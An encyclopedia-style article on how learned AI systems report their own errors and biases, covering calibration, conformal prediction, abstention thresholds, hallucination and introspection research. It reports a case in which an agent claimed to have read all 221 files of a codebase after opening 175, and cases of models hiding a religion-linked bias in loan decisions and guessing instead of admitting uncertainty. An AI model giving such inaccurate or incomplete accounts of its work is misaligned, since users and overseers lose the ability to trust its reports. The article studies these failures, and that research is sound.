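# Self-Reporting of Errors and Bias by Learned AI Systems

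## What it takes for a system to report its own errors

In artificial intelligence, a self-report is any output in which a system describes its own behaviour, state, confidence or errors. Examples include the percentage a diagnostic program prints beside its diagnosis and a coding assistant's closing summary of what it did. Users depend on these reports because checking the work directly can take as much effort as doing it. Researchers have therefore begun to measure how often systems that learn from data report failed tasks, broken instructions, or decisions influenced by unmentioned details of the case.

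In one test in *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026) asked an agent running on Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 to review the source code of a payments service and judge whether it was ready for release. (An agent is a language model that uses tools, such as a file reader, step by step until it considers the task finished.) The log shows that the agent opened 175 of the 221 files, but it wrote in its final message that it had read all 221, "not a sample". It found three of the four defects the researchers had planted. The fourth, a running balance that ignored whether an entry was a credit or a debit, was in one of the 46 files it had not opened.

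When the same model had to vet 240 mathematical proofs, it told the user that it had read 74 of them line by line and named the largest unread group as the main gap in its account. It caught two of three planted errors. Both reviews were incomplete and missed something, but only the second gave its reader a reason to look further. The model can write such an admission, so inability doesn't explain why the first report was false.

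### Scores and sentences

A learned system gets its behaviour from examples instead of from rules that a programmer wrote. Most current ones are neural networks, which the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a survey of general-purpose AI, describes as layers of simple connected units. During training, an algorithm adjusts the connection strengths, called weights, in response to the network's mistakes. Nobody decides what a particular weight stands for, so an engineer can't trace an error to a line of code as they could in a conventional program.

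Classifiers have the simplest form of self-report among learned systems. They sort cases into fixed classes and give each class a score. A bank's fraud classifier might give a payment 0.93 for "fraud" and 0.07 for "legitimate". The classifier produces these scores with every decision, and they are its only self-report. It cannot also report that the payment comes from a country absent from its training data. A distribution shift is a difference like this between the cases a system was trained on and the cases it is now used on.

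A language model writes text piece by piece, computing a probability for every possible next piece at each step. These probabilities measure how likely the wording is, not whether the finished claim is true, so a false sentence in a familiar form can have a high probability. The model produces statements about its own work, such as "I am 90% sure" or "I read every file", by the same process as its answers. It can therefore report on far more than a classifier can, but it can also report things that never happened.

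Many language models also write out reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer. This tends to improve accuracy on hard problems. Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues (2026), in *Biases in the Blind Spot*, treat the chain of thought as one more output that people can monitor. They do not treat it as ground truth about the model's underlying computation, even though it looks like an account of how the model reached its answer.

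Two kinds of later training shape what a model reports. Fine-tuning trains an existing model further on a smaller, chosen set of examples. Reinforcement learning makes rewarded outputs more likely, and developers often base the reward on something a program can check, such as whether code passes its tests. Feng, Goodman and colleagues (2026), in *When Do Models Admit They Are Wrong?*, point out that such a reward defines success but usually does not constrain other behaviour, including what the model writes after it fails.

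### Four conditions for a useful report

A system's report of its own error is useful only if the failure leaves a trace inside the system, the system can read that trace, the system is disposed to report the error, and someone receives the report. Any one of these conditions can fail while the others are met, and fixing one may not fix another.

The agent that skipped 46 files left clear evidence of its error, because its tool calls and their results are in the text the model works from. Smyth and colleagues count a claim as false only where that record contradicts it. Other errors may leave much less evidence. In a side test, the researchers gave a model a single defective proof and asked for the usual sign-off. Runs that approved the proof restated the faulty step in its correct form without mentioning the change. The researchers suggest, only as an interpretation, that the model had reconstructed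 a familiar argument instead of checking the one in the file. If so, the model's processing may have contained no sign of the error, in which case even a perfectly honest model would not have reported it.

Researchers look for information inside a network with probes, small classifiers that take the network's internal activity as input. *Attention Deficits in Language Models* (2026) reports on trials in which a model picked the wrong answer from a set of candidates. In one condition, a probe on the network's last layer could still recover the right answer 73.9% of the time, 37 times the rate of chance. The network therefore held information about the right answer that its output did not reflect. But the probe is separate from the model, and its success does not establish that the model can put that information into words.

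There is a further catch with probes that predict whether an answer will be right. Such a probe may be responding to the question and not to the model. *Masked by Consensus* (2026) writes the hidden state, the list of numbers inside the network, as a combination of two parts:

$$\mathbf{h} \approx \mathbf{z}_{public} \oplus \mathbf{z}_{private}$$

The public part consists of features of the question that any model could detect, such as its subject area. The private part consists of facts about this model on this occasion, such as whether it retrieved the relevant memory. Only the private part could give a system privileged access, meaning information about itself that an outside observer of its inputs and outputs lacks.

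A standard test for privileged access trains a model and a second, different model on records of the first model's behaviour. Both then predict what the first model will do in new cases. If the first model predicts itself better than the second does, it must be drawing on something the records do not contain. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) ran this test in both directions with two small open models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, and the second model did as well as the first each time. Earlier results of this kind are mixed. Reports from a model without privileged access can still be accurate, but they give no advantage over a monitor (a separate model, program or person that checks the system's outputs for failures).

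A system's disposition to report an error is separate from whether it has a trace of the error and can read it. Feng and colleagues break the admission of a failure into steps: the model checks its answer, reaches a point where a report could begin, starts the report and completes it. In their main arithmetic task, the models nearly always reached the point where a report could begin, with a median probability of 0.952 over 40 combinations of model version and report wording, but how often they went on to admit the failure varied widely. The researchers add that they cannot tell from this whether a silent model failed to recognise its error or recognised it without expressing it. Much of the evidence in this field is similarly ambiguous, because a missing trace, an unreadable one and a weak disposition to report can all result in silence. In the file-review case, unusually, the log shows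 that a trace existed, so the fault must lie in how the model used a long record or in what it tends to write at the end of a job.

An accurate error report can still fail to reach anyone who will act on it. Agents now hand parts of a task to subagents, which are further copies or other models that do the reading and send back a summary, and an admitted gap has to be repeated in each summary to reach the user. False assurances can be passed on in the same way. Smyth and colleagues cite Anthropic's documentation for Opus 5, which acknowledges that the model can pass on subagents' claims without verifying them. The final report goes to a person, and people are prone to automation bias, which the *International AI Safety Report 2026* defines as reliance on automated systems without sufficient scrutiny of their outputs. Experiments tend not to test whether anyone acts on a report, because the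 experimenter reads everything. Outside the laboratory, this depends on institutions such as incident reporting, the practice of documenting and sharing cases in which an AI system failed or someone misused it in a potentially harmful way.

### Failure disclosure and its neighbours

Failure disclosure means admitting that an attempt failed, rather than staying silent or claiming success. It is easy to confuse with three other properties. An invented puzzle, similar to the arithmetic task Feng and colleagues use, helps to distinguish them. The model must combine 2, 3, 5 and 7, using each once, to make 41. It proposes 5 × 7 + 2 + 3, which equals 40.

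If a model is asked for an expression that equals 41 and gives one that equals 40, its answer is incorrect, whatever it writes afterwards. The model discloses the failure if it adds that the expression equals 40 and that it has found no solution. It does not disclose the failure if it stops after the expression or writes "= 41". Replacing the expression with 5 × 7 + 2 × 3, which does equal 41, is self-correction. A model can disclose a failure without knowing how to correct it, or correct it without mentioning it.

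Calibration is how closely stated confidence matches the share of answers that are correct, so it describes a large set of answers rather than any single one. A model that assigns 70% confidence to every puzzle and solves 70% of them is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence doesn't indicate which puzzles it got wrong.

Failure disclosure is the share of failed attempts that a model reports as failures, so a weak model can have a higher rate than a strong one. A model can therefore get better at a task without getting better at reporting its failures.

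### Two meanings of bias

Unlike these errors, bias often has no right answer to compare with. In one example from Arcuschin and colleagues, Claude Sonnet 4, an older Anthropic model, received two versions of a loan application that had identical finances but differed in one sentence about the applicant's religious affiliation. The model rejected one, citing the debt-to-income ratio as an insurmountable concern, and approved the other on the grounds that the applicant's creditworthiness outweighed the same ratio. Neither answer cited religion as a reason. Across 2,500 applications, the model approved those with a minority religion 3.7 percentage points more often.

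Arcuschin and colleagues use "bias" to mean a systematic shift in decisions caused by some attribute of the case, whether or not the shift is unfair. One model in their hiring tests favoured candidates with better Spanish, which could be sensible for a job that involves Spanish-speaking customers and hard to justify for one that doesn't. An experiment can establish that the shift exists, but deciding whether it is unfair requires a judgement about what the decision ought to depend on.

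A hidden bias, one that the decision-maker does not state among its reasons, is harder to self-report than a skipped file. The agent's log recorded which files it had opened, but a single loan application contains no record of what the model would have decided without the sentence on religion. To report the bias, the model would have to predict its own behaviour in a case it has not seen, which is the skill that *Would this change your answer?* tested. The decisions with and without that sentence might also each seem reasonable alone, so the bias only becomes visible when someone compares them.

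### How good is a warning?

Any report or check that flags failures can miss a real failure or flag a sound output. Recall is the share of real failures that it catches. The false-positive rate is the share of sound outputs that it flags. Precision is the share of its flags that are correct.

In a hypothetical example, a system produces 10,000 outputs, of which 5% fail. Its self-reports have a recall of 80% and a false-positive rate of 2%.

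| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Failed | 400 | 100 | 500 |
| Sound | 190 | 9,310 | 9,500 |
| Total | 590 | 9,410 | 10,000 |

The reports flag 590 outputs, of which 400 are failures and 190 are false alarms, a precision of 68%. They miss another 100 failures, which make up 1.06% of the 9,410 unflagged outputs. A user who rechecks the 590 flagged outputs and trusts the rest lowers the failure rate among trusted outputs from 5% to about 1%.

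Precision depends on how common failures are as well as on the quality of the reports. With failure rate *p*, recall *r* and false-positive rate *f*,

$$\text{precision} = \frac{r\,p}{r\,p + f\,(1-p)}$$

With the same detection and false-alarm rates, a system that fails only 0.5% of the time would flag 40 of its 50 failures and raise 199 false alarms. Precision would drop to about 17%, and users may well stop reading the flags if five in six are groundless. The table also weights all failures equally. If the 100 missed failures include the most serious ones, 1.06% is a poor measure of the remaining risk.

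Filling in such a table takes knowledge of which outputs really failed, and that knowledge has to come from somewhere other than the reports.

### Sources of evidence

Theoretical work can partly do without such knowledge. A proof about confidence scores holds for every system that meets its assumptions, but it doesn't show how often real systems reach the limit it describes. In laboratory tests, the experimenter sets or measures a state inside a model and compares it with the model's description, which helps show whether a trace exists and whether the model can read it. Training experiments change what is rewarded and measure whether admissions become more frequent, so they mostly provide evidence about the model's disposition to admit errors.

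Psychology experiments provide a human baseline for reporting bias, since people also leave things out when they explain their decisions. Comparing a statistical tool's records with real outcomes can reveal errors that fall unevenly on different groups, even when overall accuracy is good. A paired-input test changes one attribute of a case, holds the rest fixed and compares the decisions, as with the two loan applications. The test can show, without access to the model's internals, that the attribute made the difference, but only for attributes that someone thought to vary.

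Logs of working agents are the evidence closest to ordinary use. Readers can directly compare what a system reported with what it did, but they can rarely tell from the logs why the two differ. Technical checks and monitors can be scored on the failures they find that the system did not report. Audits (planned examinations by someone other than the system) and incident reports provide evidence about whether anyone who can act on a failure learns of it.

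## Theory: what a confidence score can and cannot reveal

Theory covers confidence scores better than other kinds of self-report, because anyone with enough labelled cases can check how often answers with a score of, say, 0.93 are right. It gives fairly good reason to trust such scores on cases like those in the training data, but little reason to trust them on unfamiliar cases, where users most need a warning.

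### How a network produces a probability

The last layer of a classifier computes a raw number for each class, called a logit, which can be positive or negative and of any size. The softmax function turns the logits $z_1, \dots, z_K$ into positive numbers that add up to 1:

$$\hat{p}_k = \frac{e^{z_k}}{\sum_{j=1}^{K} e^{z_j}}$$

If a fraud classifier computes scores of 2.6 for "fraud" and 0 for "legitimate", the softmax gives 13.46/14.46, or 0.93, for fraud and 0.07 for legitimate. These two outputs add up to 1 for any input, even a corrupted record that belongs to neither class. The formula does not make 0.93 match the real frequency of fraud, so any match has to come from training.

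### Why training favours calibration

Training adjusts the network to reduce a loss, a number that measures how bad its predictions were. A loss is a proper scoring rule if predicting the true probability gives the lowest average loss. Suppose that 70% of payments of a certain kind are fraudulent and the classifier gives all of them the score $v$. Under the squared loss, each fraudulent payment costs $(1-v)^2$ and each legitimate one costs $v^2$, so the average is

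$$0.7(1-v)^2 + 0.3v^2 = (v-0.7)^2 + 0.21$$

The average is lowest at $v = 0.7$. A score of 0.9 would raise it from 0.21 to 0.25, so exaggeration is penalized even though fraud is the more likely class. Cross-entropy, the usual loss for classifiers and for the first stage of language-model training, has the same property.

This argument assumes that the network can give any probability to any kind of case. When it can't, a proper loss can produce miscalibrated scores. *When Does Optimizing a Proper Loss Yield Calibration?* (Błasiok, Gopalan and colleagues, 2023) shows this with a small example. One class is spread evenly over the numbers from −3 to 1 and the other over those from −1 to 3, so the true probability of the second class is 0 below −1, one half between −1 and 1, and 1 above 1. Logistic regression, a simple classifier whose score has to follow a smooth S-shaped curve, cannot match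 those two steps. The curve with the lowest loss is badly miscalibrated, although a constant score of 0.5 would be perfectly calibrated.

Błasiok and colleagues prove that a predictor is close to calibrated exactly when no mild adjustment of its outputs, such as turning every 0.9 into 0.8, would reduce its loss by much. A deep network could make such an adjustment with a few extra layers, so thorough training should already have made any that helps. This argument about training is a heuristic rather than a proof, and it concerns the loss on new cases from the same source, which can be much higher than the loss on the training examples.

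### Measuring calibration error

The most common measure, expected calibration error, groups predictions into bins by confidence. In each bin $B_m$ it compares the average confidence with the share of correct answers, and it weights the gap by the number of predictions in the bin:

$$\text{ECE} = \sum_{m} \frac{|B_m|}{n}\,\bigl|\text{acc}(B_m) - \text{conf}(B_m)\bigr|$$

A hypothetical classifier with 1,000 predictions might give these figures:

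| Confidence bin | Predictions | Average confidence | Share correct | Gap | Weighted gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6–0.7 | 100 | 0.65 | 0.60 | 0.05 | 0.005 |
| 0.7–0.8 | 200 | 0.75 | 0.70 | 0.05 | 0.010 |
| 0.8–0.9 | 200 | 0.85 | 0.75 | 0.10 | 0.020 |
| 0.9–1.0 | 500 | 0.97 | 0.87 | 0.10 | 0.050 |
| All | 1,000 | 0.87 | 0.785 | | **0.085** |

The error is 8.5%, and most of it comes from the top bin. At 97% confidence, 15 of the 500 answers in that bin should be wrong, but 65 are.

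A confidence score with zero calibration error is still not useful if it is the same for every prediction. Scores can also be calibrated to biased labels.

### Overconfident networks

In 2005, Niculescu-Mizil and Caruana found that neural networks typically gave well-calibrated probabilities. Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017), in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, found that the larger networks of the next decade did not. On CIFAR-100, a collection of small photographs in 100 classes, the calibration error was 4.9% for an old five-layer network and 16.5% for a more accurate 110-layer network.

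The researchers traced this to a late phase of training. Once a network classifies nearly all its training examples correctly, it can still reduce the training loss by becoming more confident about them. In one run, this phase lowered the share of new images the network got wrong from 29% to 27% but made its probabilities for new images worse, as measured by the loss.

Their remedy, temperature scaling, divides every logit by one number $T$, which the developer picks using labelled cases held back from training. With $T = 2$, the fraud score of 0.93 becomes 0.79. On CIFAR-100, the method cut the large network's calibration error from 16.5% to 1.3%. Temperature scaling never changes which class scores highest, so the network makes the same mistakes with less confidence. It also assumes that later cases come from the same distribution as the held-back ones.

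The confidence scores of newer networks often need less correction. Błasiok and colleagues suggest that older image networks fitted small datasets so closely that a low training loss was weak evidence of a low loss on new images, while current networks train on so much data that the two losses are nearly equal.

With language models, later training can undo this. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) reproduces OpenAI's plots for GPT-4 on multiple-choice questions, where the scores were well calibrated before reinforcement learning but not after. *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance* (Moon, 2026) found a similar change in four families of small open models. Overconfidence rose by 9.3 percentage points between fine-tuning on example answers and the next stage, training towards preferred answers, while accuracy hardly changed. After temperature scaling, models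 from the two stages were about equally well calibrated, so the later training had mostly stretched the scale without destroying the information in the scores.

### When the cases change

A classifier's calibration depends on the population of cases it is used on. Suppose that 10% of a bank's payments are fraudulent, and that 90% of the payments the classifier scores at 0.9 are fraudulent. The bank then uses the classifier in a market where only 1% of payments are fraudulent, though fraudulent and legitimate payments each look the same as before. The odds of fraud at any given score fall by a factor of 11. At a score of 0.9, they fall from 9:1 to 9:11, so only 45% of those payments are fraudulent. The classifier still gives each payment the same score as before, so the score does not reveal the change.

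Inputs can also be unlike anything in the training data. *Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (2021) cites an earlier comparison in which both accuracy and calibration deteriorated under distribution shift. One might hope that a network would at least become less confident as its inputs become stranger, but Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018), in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data*, proved that a very common type does the opposite. In a ReLU network, each unit passes on its input if it is positive and outputs zero otherwise, so the whole network consists of linear pieces. If one multiplies an input $x$ by an ever larger number $\alpha$, it eventually stays within a single piece, where each logit has the form

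$$z_k(\alpha x) = \alpha\,(v_k \cdot x) + a_k$$

with $v_k$ and $a_k$ fixed. Unless two classes tie, the leading logit's margin grows in proportion to $\alpha$ and the softmax pushes its probability towards 1. A margin of 2.6 gives 0.93 in a two-class problem, and a margin of 26 gives a number within a hundred-billionth of 1.

Confidence cannot grow without bound on images, because pixel values have a maximum, as *A Unified Survey on Anomaly, Novelty, Open-Set, and Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2021) points out. Hein and colleagues also reduced overconfidence on inputs far from the data by training networks to give low confidence there. *Preventing Arbitrarily High Confidence on Far-Away Data in Point-Estimated Discriminative Neural Networks* (2023) adds an extra class to the network and proves that this class dominates far from the training data. The proof concerns very distant inputs,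 so it does not cover a new type of fraud that closely resembles ordinary payments, which is probably a more common problem.

Even a poorly calibrated score can help rank cases. Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016), in *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks*, used the probability of the top class to detect mistakes and unfamiliar inputs, which tend to receive lower probabilities than correct answers. They also warned that this probability is misleading when read in isolation as a measure of confidence. A user can send the lowest-scoring tenth of cases to a person without trusting any individual score.

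Distribution shift remains a problem for larger models. Kalai and colleagues list it among the causes of false statements by language models, and give the example of asking whether a pound of feathers or a pound of lead is heavier. This question may be rare enough in the training data that some models get it wrong. A 2026 test of abstention by Moon shows how a change of questions can affect a carefully adjusted confidence score.

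### Abstaining below a threshold

The simplest way to act on a score is to answer only when it exceeds a threshold. *When Should LLMs Abstain?* (2026) gives the usual measures. With $C$ correct answers, $W$ wrong answers and $N$ questions,

$$\text{coverage} = \frac{C+W}{N}, \qquad \text{selective risk} = \frac{W}{C+W}$$

With a threshold of 0.9, the hypothetical classifier in the table would answer 500 of its 1,000 cases and get 65 wrong. Its coverage would be 50% and its selective risk 13%, down from 21.5% when it answers everything. But a user who took the threshold literally would expect at most 10% of the answers to be wrong.

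Moon applied such a threshold to 12 versions of open language models with 3 to 8 billion weights. Each model answered short factual questions. In a fresh chat, Moon then asked the model whether its answer was correct, took the probability of "correct" as its confidence, and recalibrated this confidence on questions with known answers. With a threshold of 0.5, the models answered 46% of the questions and were right on 71% of those. At 0.75, they answered 17% and were right on 82%.

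For those figures, Moon recalibrated the scores using questions from the same two collections as the test. Moon also recalibrated them on TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions, and applied them to PopQA, which includes many questions about obscure subjects. At the 0.75 threshold, the models then answered 29% of the questions and scored worse than if they had answered none. When the scores were recalibrated on PopQA and applied to TriviaQA, the threshold was too cautious. Moon added both analyses after the main study, but the results fit the theory that a recalibrated score depends as much on the questions used to recalibrate it as on the model.

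### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction gives a set of possible answers in place of a single one, with a guaranteed minimum for how often the set contains the right answer. In its common "split" form, the developer takes $n$ labelled cases that played no part in training and computes for each the score $s_i = 1 - \hat{p}(\text{correct class})$. This is high when the network gave the correct class a low probability. To allow a miss rate of $\alpha$, the developer uses the $k$-th smallest of these scores as a cut-off, where

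$$k = \lceil (n+1)(1-\alpha) \rceil$$

For a new case, the set contains every class whose score, 1 minus its probability, is no higher than the cut-off. With 99 labelled cases and $\alpha = 0.1$, $k$ is 90, so the cut-off is the 90th smallest score. If that score is 0.85, the set includes every class with a probability of at least 0.15. A payment with a probability of 0.93 for fraud gets the single label "fraud". A payment with 0.7 for fraud and 0.3 for legitimate gets both labels, and the bank can treat this result as an abstention and pass the payment to an employee.

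The guarantee is that

$$P\bigl(\text{the set contains the correct class}\bigr) \ge 1-\alpha$$

The proof assumes only that the labelled cases and the new one are exchangeable, meaning that every order in which they might have arrived is equally likely. The new case's score is then equally likely to have any rank among the 100 scores. It is therefore among the 90 smallest at least 90% of the time, and whenever it is, the set contains the correct class. This holds even if the network is uncalibrated or poor, although a poor network produces larger sets.

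The guarantee is only an average over all cases. Suppose that half the payments get both labels. Those sets always contain the right answer, so if 10% of all sets miss, all the misses are among the single-label sets, and 20% of the definite answers are wrong. A minority group of customers could likewise have a much higher miss rate than the rest. The guarantee also depends on exchangeability, which distribution shift breaks. If fraudsters change their methods after the bank has collected its labelled cases, the new scores are no longer equally likely to fall at any rank among the old ones, and the 90% guarantee no longer applies.

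### Why language models guess

Language models can abstain in words, without any external threshold, but they often give a plausible falsehood instead, known as a hallucination. Kalai and colleagues trace part of the cause to pretraining, the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text. They turn a language model into a classifier that labels a statement valid if the model gives it a high enough probability, and they prove that

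$$\text{rate of false statements} \;\ge\; 2 \times \text{classifier's error rate} - \frac{|V|}{|E|} - \delta$$

Here $|V|/|E|$ is the ratio of valid to false statements the model could produce, and $\delta$ measures a weak form of miscalibration in the model's text probabilities. A birthday has one right date and 364 wrong ones, so the ratio is small, and pretraining tends to make $\delta$ small too. No pattern separates true birthdays from false ones, so the classifier does badly on people with little coverage in the training data, and the model must then generate false dates. In a simplified setting, if 20% of the birthdays in the training data appear only once, a pretrained model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong.

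A calibrated model can state falsehoods confidently. When asked for a date it doesn't know, it might correctly assign each day of the year a probability of 1/365, then answer "7 March" without mentioning its uncertainty. Such errors are avoidable because a model can abstain when it is uncertain, as OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* emphasises. Experiments are needed to determine whether a model has better information about its own correctness than an outsider has.

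The second part of the argument concerns why later training does not teach models to abstain more. *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026) attributes this to the way developers grade models. Most tests give 1 point for a correct answer and 0 for anything else, including "I don't know". A model with probability $p$ of being right therefore scores $p$ points on average if it answers and none if it abstains, so answering raises its expected score even when $p$ is only 1%. Of ten popular benchmarks examined in the 2025 paper, nine gave no credit for "I don't know", and the tenth gave partial credit at most.

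A penalty for wrong answers changes the calculation. If a correct answer earns 1 point, a wrong one costs 3 and an abstention scores 0, the expected score from answering is

$$p \cdot 1 - (1-p)\cdot 3 = 4p - 3$$

This is positive only if $p > 3/4$, so answering pays only above 75% confidence. With a general penalty $L$, the condition is

$$p > \frac{L}{1+L}$$

Penalties of 0, 1 and 9 correspond to thresholds of 0%, 50% and 90%. The 2025 paper lists a penalty of 2 for the 75% threshold, but its own formula gives 3. The rule also relies on the model being calibrated. With a penalty of 3, a model that estimates a 90% chance of being right when the real chance is 60% will answer, and will lose 0.6 points per question on average.

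The arithmetic is sound, but it does not prove that grading made current models guess. Whether it did depends on how much developers select and train models for benchmark scores. Kalai and colleagues, most of whom were then at OpenAI, assert that developers do this throughout a model's development. They did not train two otherwise identical models under different grading to measure the effect.

### How often current models guess

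Kalai and colleagues gave four leading models of late 2025 the 4,326 short factual questions of the SimpleQA test, with no mention of how they would grade the answers. They report each model's average score with no penalty and with a penalty of 1. The first is the share of correct answers, and the difference between the two is the share of wrong ones. This gives, to within a percentage point or so:

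| Model | Correct | Wrong | No answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro (Google) | 71% | 28% | 1% |
| GPT-5 (OpenAI) | 49% | 44% | 7% |
| Grok 4 (xAI) | 49% | 47% | 4% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 (Anthropic) | 37% | 30% | 33% |

Gemini 3 Pro answered the most questions correctly, but on the rest it almost always gave a wrong answer rather than abstaining. Claude Opus 4.5 abstained on about half of the questions it did not answer correctly. This three-way grading has no separate category for hedged answers such as "I would guess 1962", so the table may overstate how many wrong answers were confident.

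*AA-Omniscience* (2025), a benchmark that penalises wrong guesses, defines "hallucination rate" as the share of wrong guesses among the questions a model cannot answer. Figures for newer models are available only second-hand. The website Live in the Future reports rates of 86% for GPT-5.5, 50% for Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview and 36% for Claude Opus 4.7, all with an accuracy of about 57%. If these figures are right, models with nearly equal knowledge differ greatly in how readily they guess.

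Smaller models differ in the same way. In *KGHaluBench* (2026), Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-9B both described 38.8% of the test's subjects correctly, but Llama abstained more, so it gave false descriptions of 30%, compared with Gemma's 58.7%. Models can also abstain too much, as GPT-5-Mini and Claude Sonnet 4 did when they declined about half the questions. *Jais 3* (2026), a developer's report on its own Arabic-centred models, describes them as mostly abstaining when they lack the answer, while two of the three frontier models in its comparison nearly always guess. The developer has an interest in favouring its own models, but the comparison suggests that developers can change this behaviour.

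### Does changed grading help?

Changing how systems are graded could help by making cautious ones look better to the people who choose between them. Kalai and colleagues tested this with a safeguard that has the model answer twice and abstain if the answers disagree. The safeguard cut wrong answers in all four models but also lowered their accuracy, from 49% to 36% in Grok 4, so a developer who looked only at accuracy would reject it. When the researchers stated the scoring rule in the question and graded by it, the safeguard raised every model's score at every penalty for wrong answers, including zero. With no penalty, the instructions ruled out abstaining, so the model used its second attempt to choose the better answer.

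Stating the grading rule could also change what a model does. The prompts offered partial credit for abstaining, and half a point creates the same incentive as a 1-point penalty for wrong answers. Grok 4 scored 0.22 on the penalty scale when told of the half point, up from 0.02 when the question did not mention grading. Claude Opus 4.5's accuracy rose from 37% to 46% when it was told instead to make its best guess, so it had earlier abstained on some questions it could answer correctly. All four models abstained more as the stated threshold rose, but not enough. At penalties of 3 and 9 their scores were negative, so each would have done better by never answering. *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?* (2026) likewise found that scores fell far below zero as the penalty grew. Telling models to use their stated confidence when deciding whether to abstain made almost no difference.

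The small open models in Moon's study responded to the wording of the prompt but hardly at all to the threshold it stated. With the threshold at 75%, adding a line that told the model to reply with only an answer or "I abstain" raised the average abstention rate from 20% to 91%. With that line in place, raising the threshold from 50% to 90% lowered abstention by 0.8 points, although a higher threshold should increase abstention. The rate was already too high to rise much, but abstention also fell without the line, by 5.5 points. *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026) reports a similar problem with Google's Gemma 3 27B. The model abstained on under 5% of questions until the threshold reached 80%, so the researchers generated 20 paraphrases of the prompt to find one that worked better. A high abstention rate is therefore weak evidence that a model is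 deciding based on how likely it is to be correct.

Moon also tested the comparison itself by showing models a candidate answer, telling them the probability that it was correct, and asking whether to give it or abstain. On a scale where 1 means following the threshold exactly and 0 means ignoring it, the 12 versions averaged 0.04. The prompt supplied the probability, so poor knowledge of their own accuracy cannot be the whole explanation. Two larger models, Qwen3-14B and Phi-4, scored much higher (0.46 and 0.31), but on ordinary questions the threshold still barely affected how often they abstained.

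Developers can instead put the penalty into training. *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets* (2026) sets out a reward of 1 for a correct answer, 0 for an abstention and $-p/(1-p)$ for a wrong answer, where $p$ is now the accuracy the user asks for in the prompt. An earlier attempt to train one model on the full range of targets had failed, which its developers blamed on noise from mixing so many targets.

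Moon tried a simpler method, fine-tuning a 7-billion-weight OLMo 3 model on examples of when to answer at thresholds of 50% and 90%. The model then answered 31% of questions at the 50% threshold but only 17% at an easier 30% threshold it had not seen in training. Training on four thresholds corrected this order. However, asking for a reply of a few words still made both versions answer over 90% of the questions at the 75% threshold. *Honesty over Accuracy* (2025) got better results and, by Moon's account, trained a separate model for each penalty. At high penalties those models beat an external confidence threshold, but the developer has to set the penalty for an error before training, and users cannot change it in the prompt.

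## Laboratory tests of whether models know their own states

A model's confidence is useful as a warning only if it helps predict the model's errors, and a second model might predict them just as well from reading the question. Researchers have tested whether models can also use information about their own internal states, usually by measuring or altering a model's internal activity and comparing the result with what the model reports. Some of these tests suggest that models can, but the effects are small or unreliable, and most of the tests concern states that have little to do with making a mistake.

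### Why an accurate report is not enough

Sampling temperature is a setting that controls how random a model's word choices are. Comsa and Shanahan reported in 2025 that a model could correctly identify its own temperature after writing a sentence. *In-Context Neurofeedback* (Aoki, Takatsuki and colleagues, 2026) describes later work by Song and colleagues that cast doubt on this result. The model generally reported a high temperature when the prompt asked for a "crazy" sentence and a low one when it asked for a "factual" sentence, whatever the real setting. A different model that saw the same prompt and sentence could also infer the temperature, so the first model's report was not evidence of privileged access to its own state.

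Song and colleagues require a self-report to be more reliable than any method a third party could use with the same amount of computation or less. This is a stricter standard than requiring information that an outside observer lacks.

Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026), in *Can LLMs Introspect?*, argue that introspection in the strong sense also requires second-order computation. A first-order representation is about the task, such as whether a film review is positive, while a second-order representation is about another of the model's states, such as "I produced this answer by guessing". Language models compute everything from their hidden states, even when they classify a review, so using those states is not enough to count as introspection.

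To show that a self-report can meet one condition without the other, Singh and colleagues imagine a rule that prints "my activations were altered" whenever a hidden state exceeds a certain size. (Activations are the numbers a network computes as it processes an input.) This rule could detect tampering reliably, using information that no outsider has, without containing any representation of tampering. Other accurate self-descriptions need no access to internal states. Lindsey (2026), in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, gives the example of a model that correctly calls itself a transformer-based language model because it learned to do so in training.

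Someone who only wants to know when a system has failed may not care whether it uses second-order computation, since a crude rule that reliably flagged bad answers would be enough. The distinction matters more when deciding how far to trust a report in a new situation. Singh and colleagues suggest that a real representation of "my processing is abnormal" should respond to many kinds of abnormality, unlike a detector that responds only to large numbers.

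### Models that predict themselves

*Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (Kadavath et al., 2022) reported early positive results. According to Lindsey, it found that larger models gave fairly well-calibrated probabilities when the question listed possible answers in the right format, and that fine-tuning could teach a model to predict whether it knew an answer. Neither finding shows that the model knew more about itself than an outsider could.

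Binder and colleagues made that comparison in *Looking Inward* (2024). Unlike the small open models in *Would this change your answer?*, their fine-tuned model predicted its own behaviour in hypothetical situations better than a second model did. According to *Masked by Consensus*, Binder and colleagues found this advantage was often limited to simple tasks.

Their result has two possible explanations that don't involve second-order computation. Binder and colleagues acknowledge that the model might work out internally what it would answer and then report a property of that answer. This would still be privileged access, because an outsider cannot run the model's computation from the prompt alone. Song and colleagues propose that any model predicts similar models best, and that a model is most similar to itself. Lindsey accepts that models predict themselves better than they predict others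 but does not count this as introspection.

### Probes for right and wrong answers

*Masked by Consensus* makes the same comparison for errors, using probes instead of reports. The researchers had three models with 7 to 9 billion weights (Qwen-2.5-7B, Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-9B) answer factual questions from TriviaQA, Mintaka and HotpotQA and mathematics questions from MATH and GSM1K. They marked each answer right or wrong. They also recorded the model's hidden state at the end of each question, before it had written anything, and trained probes to predict from that state whether the answer would be right.

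For example, one probe predicted Llama's successes from Llama's own hidden states, and others predicted them from the hidden states of Gemma or Qwen on the same questions. If Llama's states hold private information about its success, the probe that uses them should predict most accurately. The measure was AUC, the probability that a probe gives a higher score to a randomly chosen question the model got right than to one it got wrong. An AUC of 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

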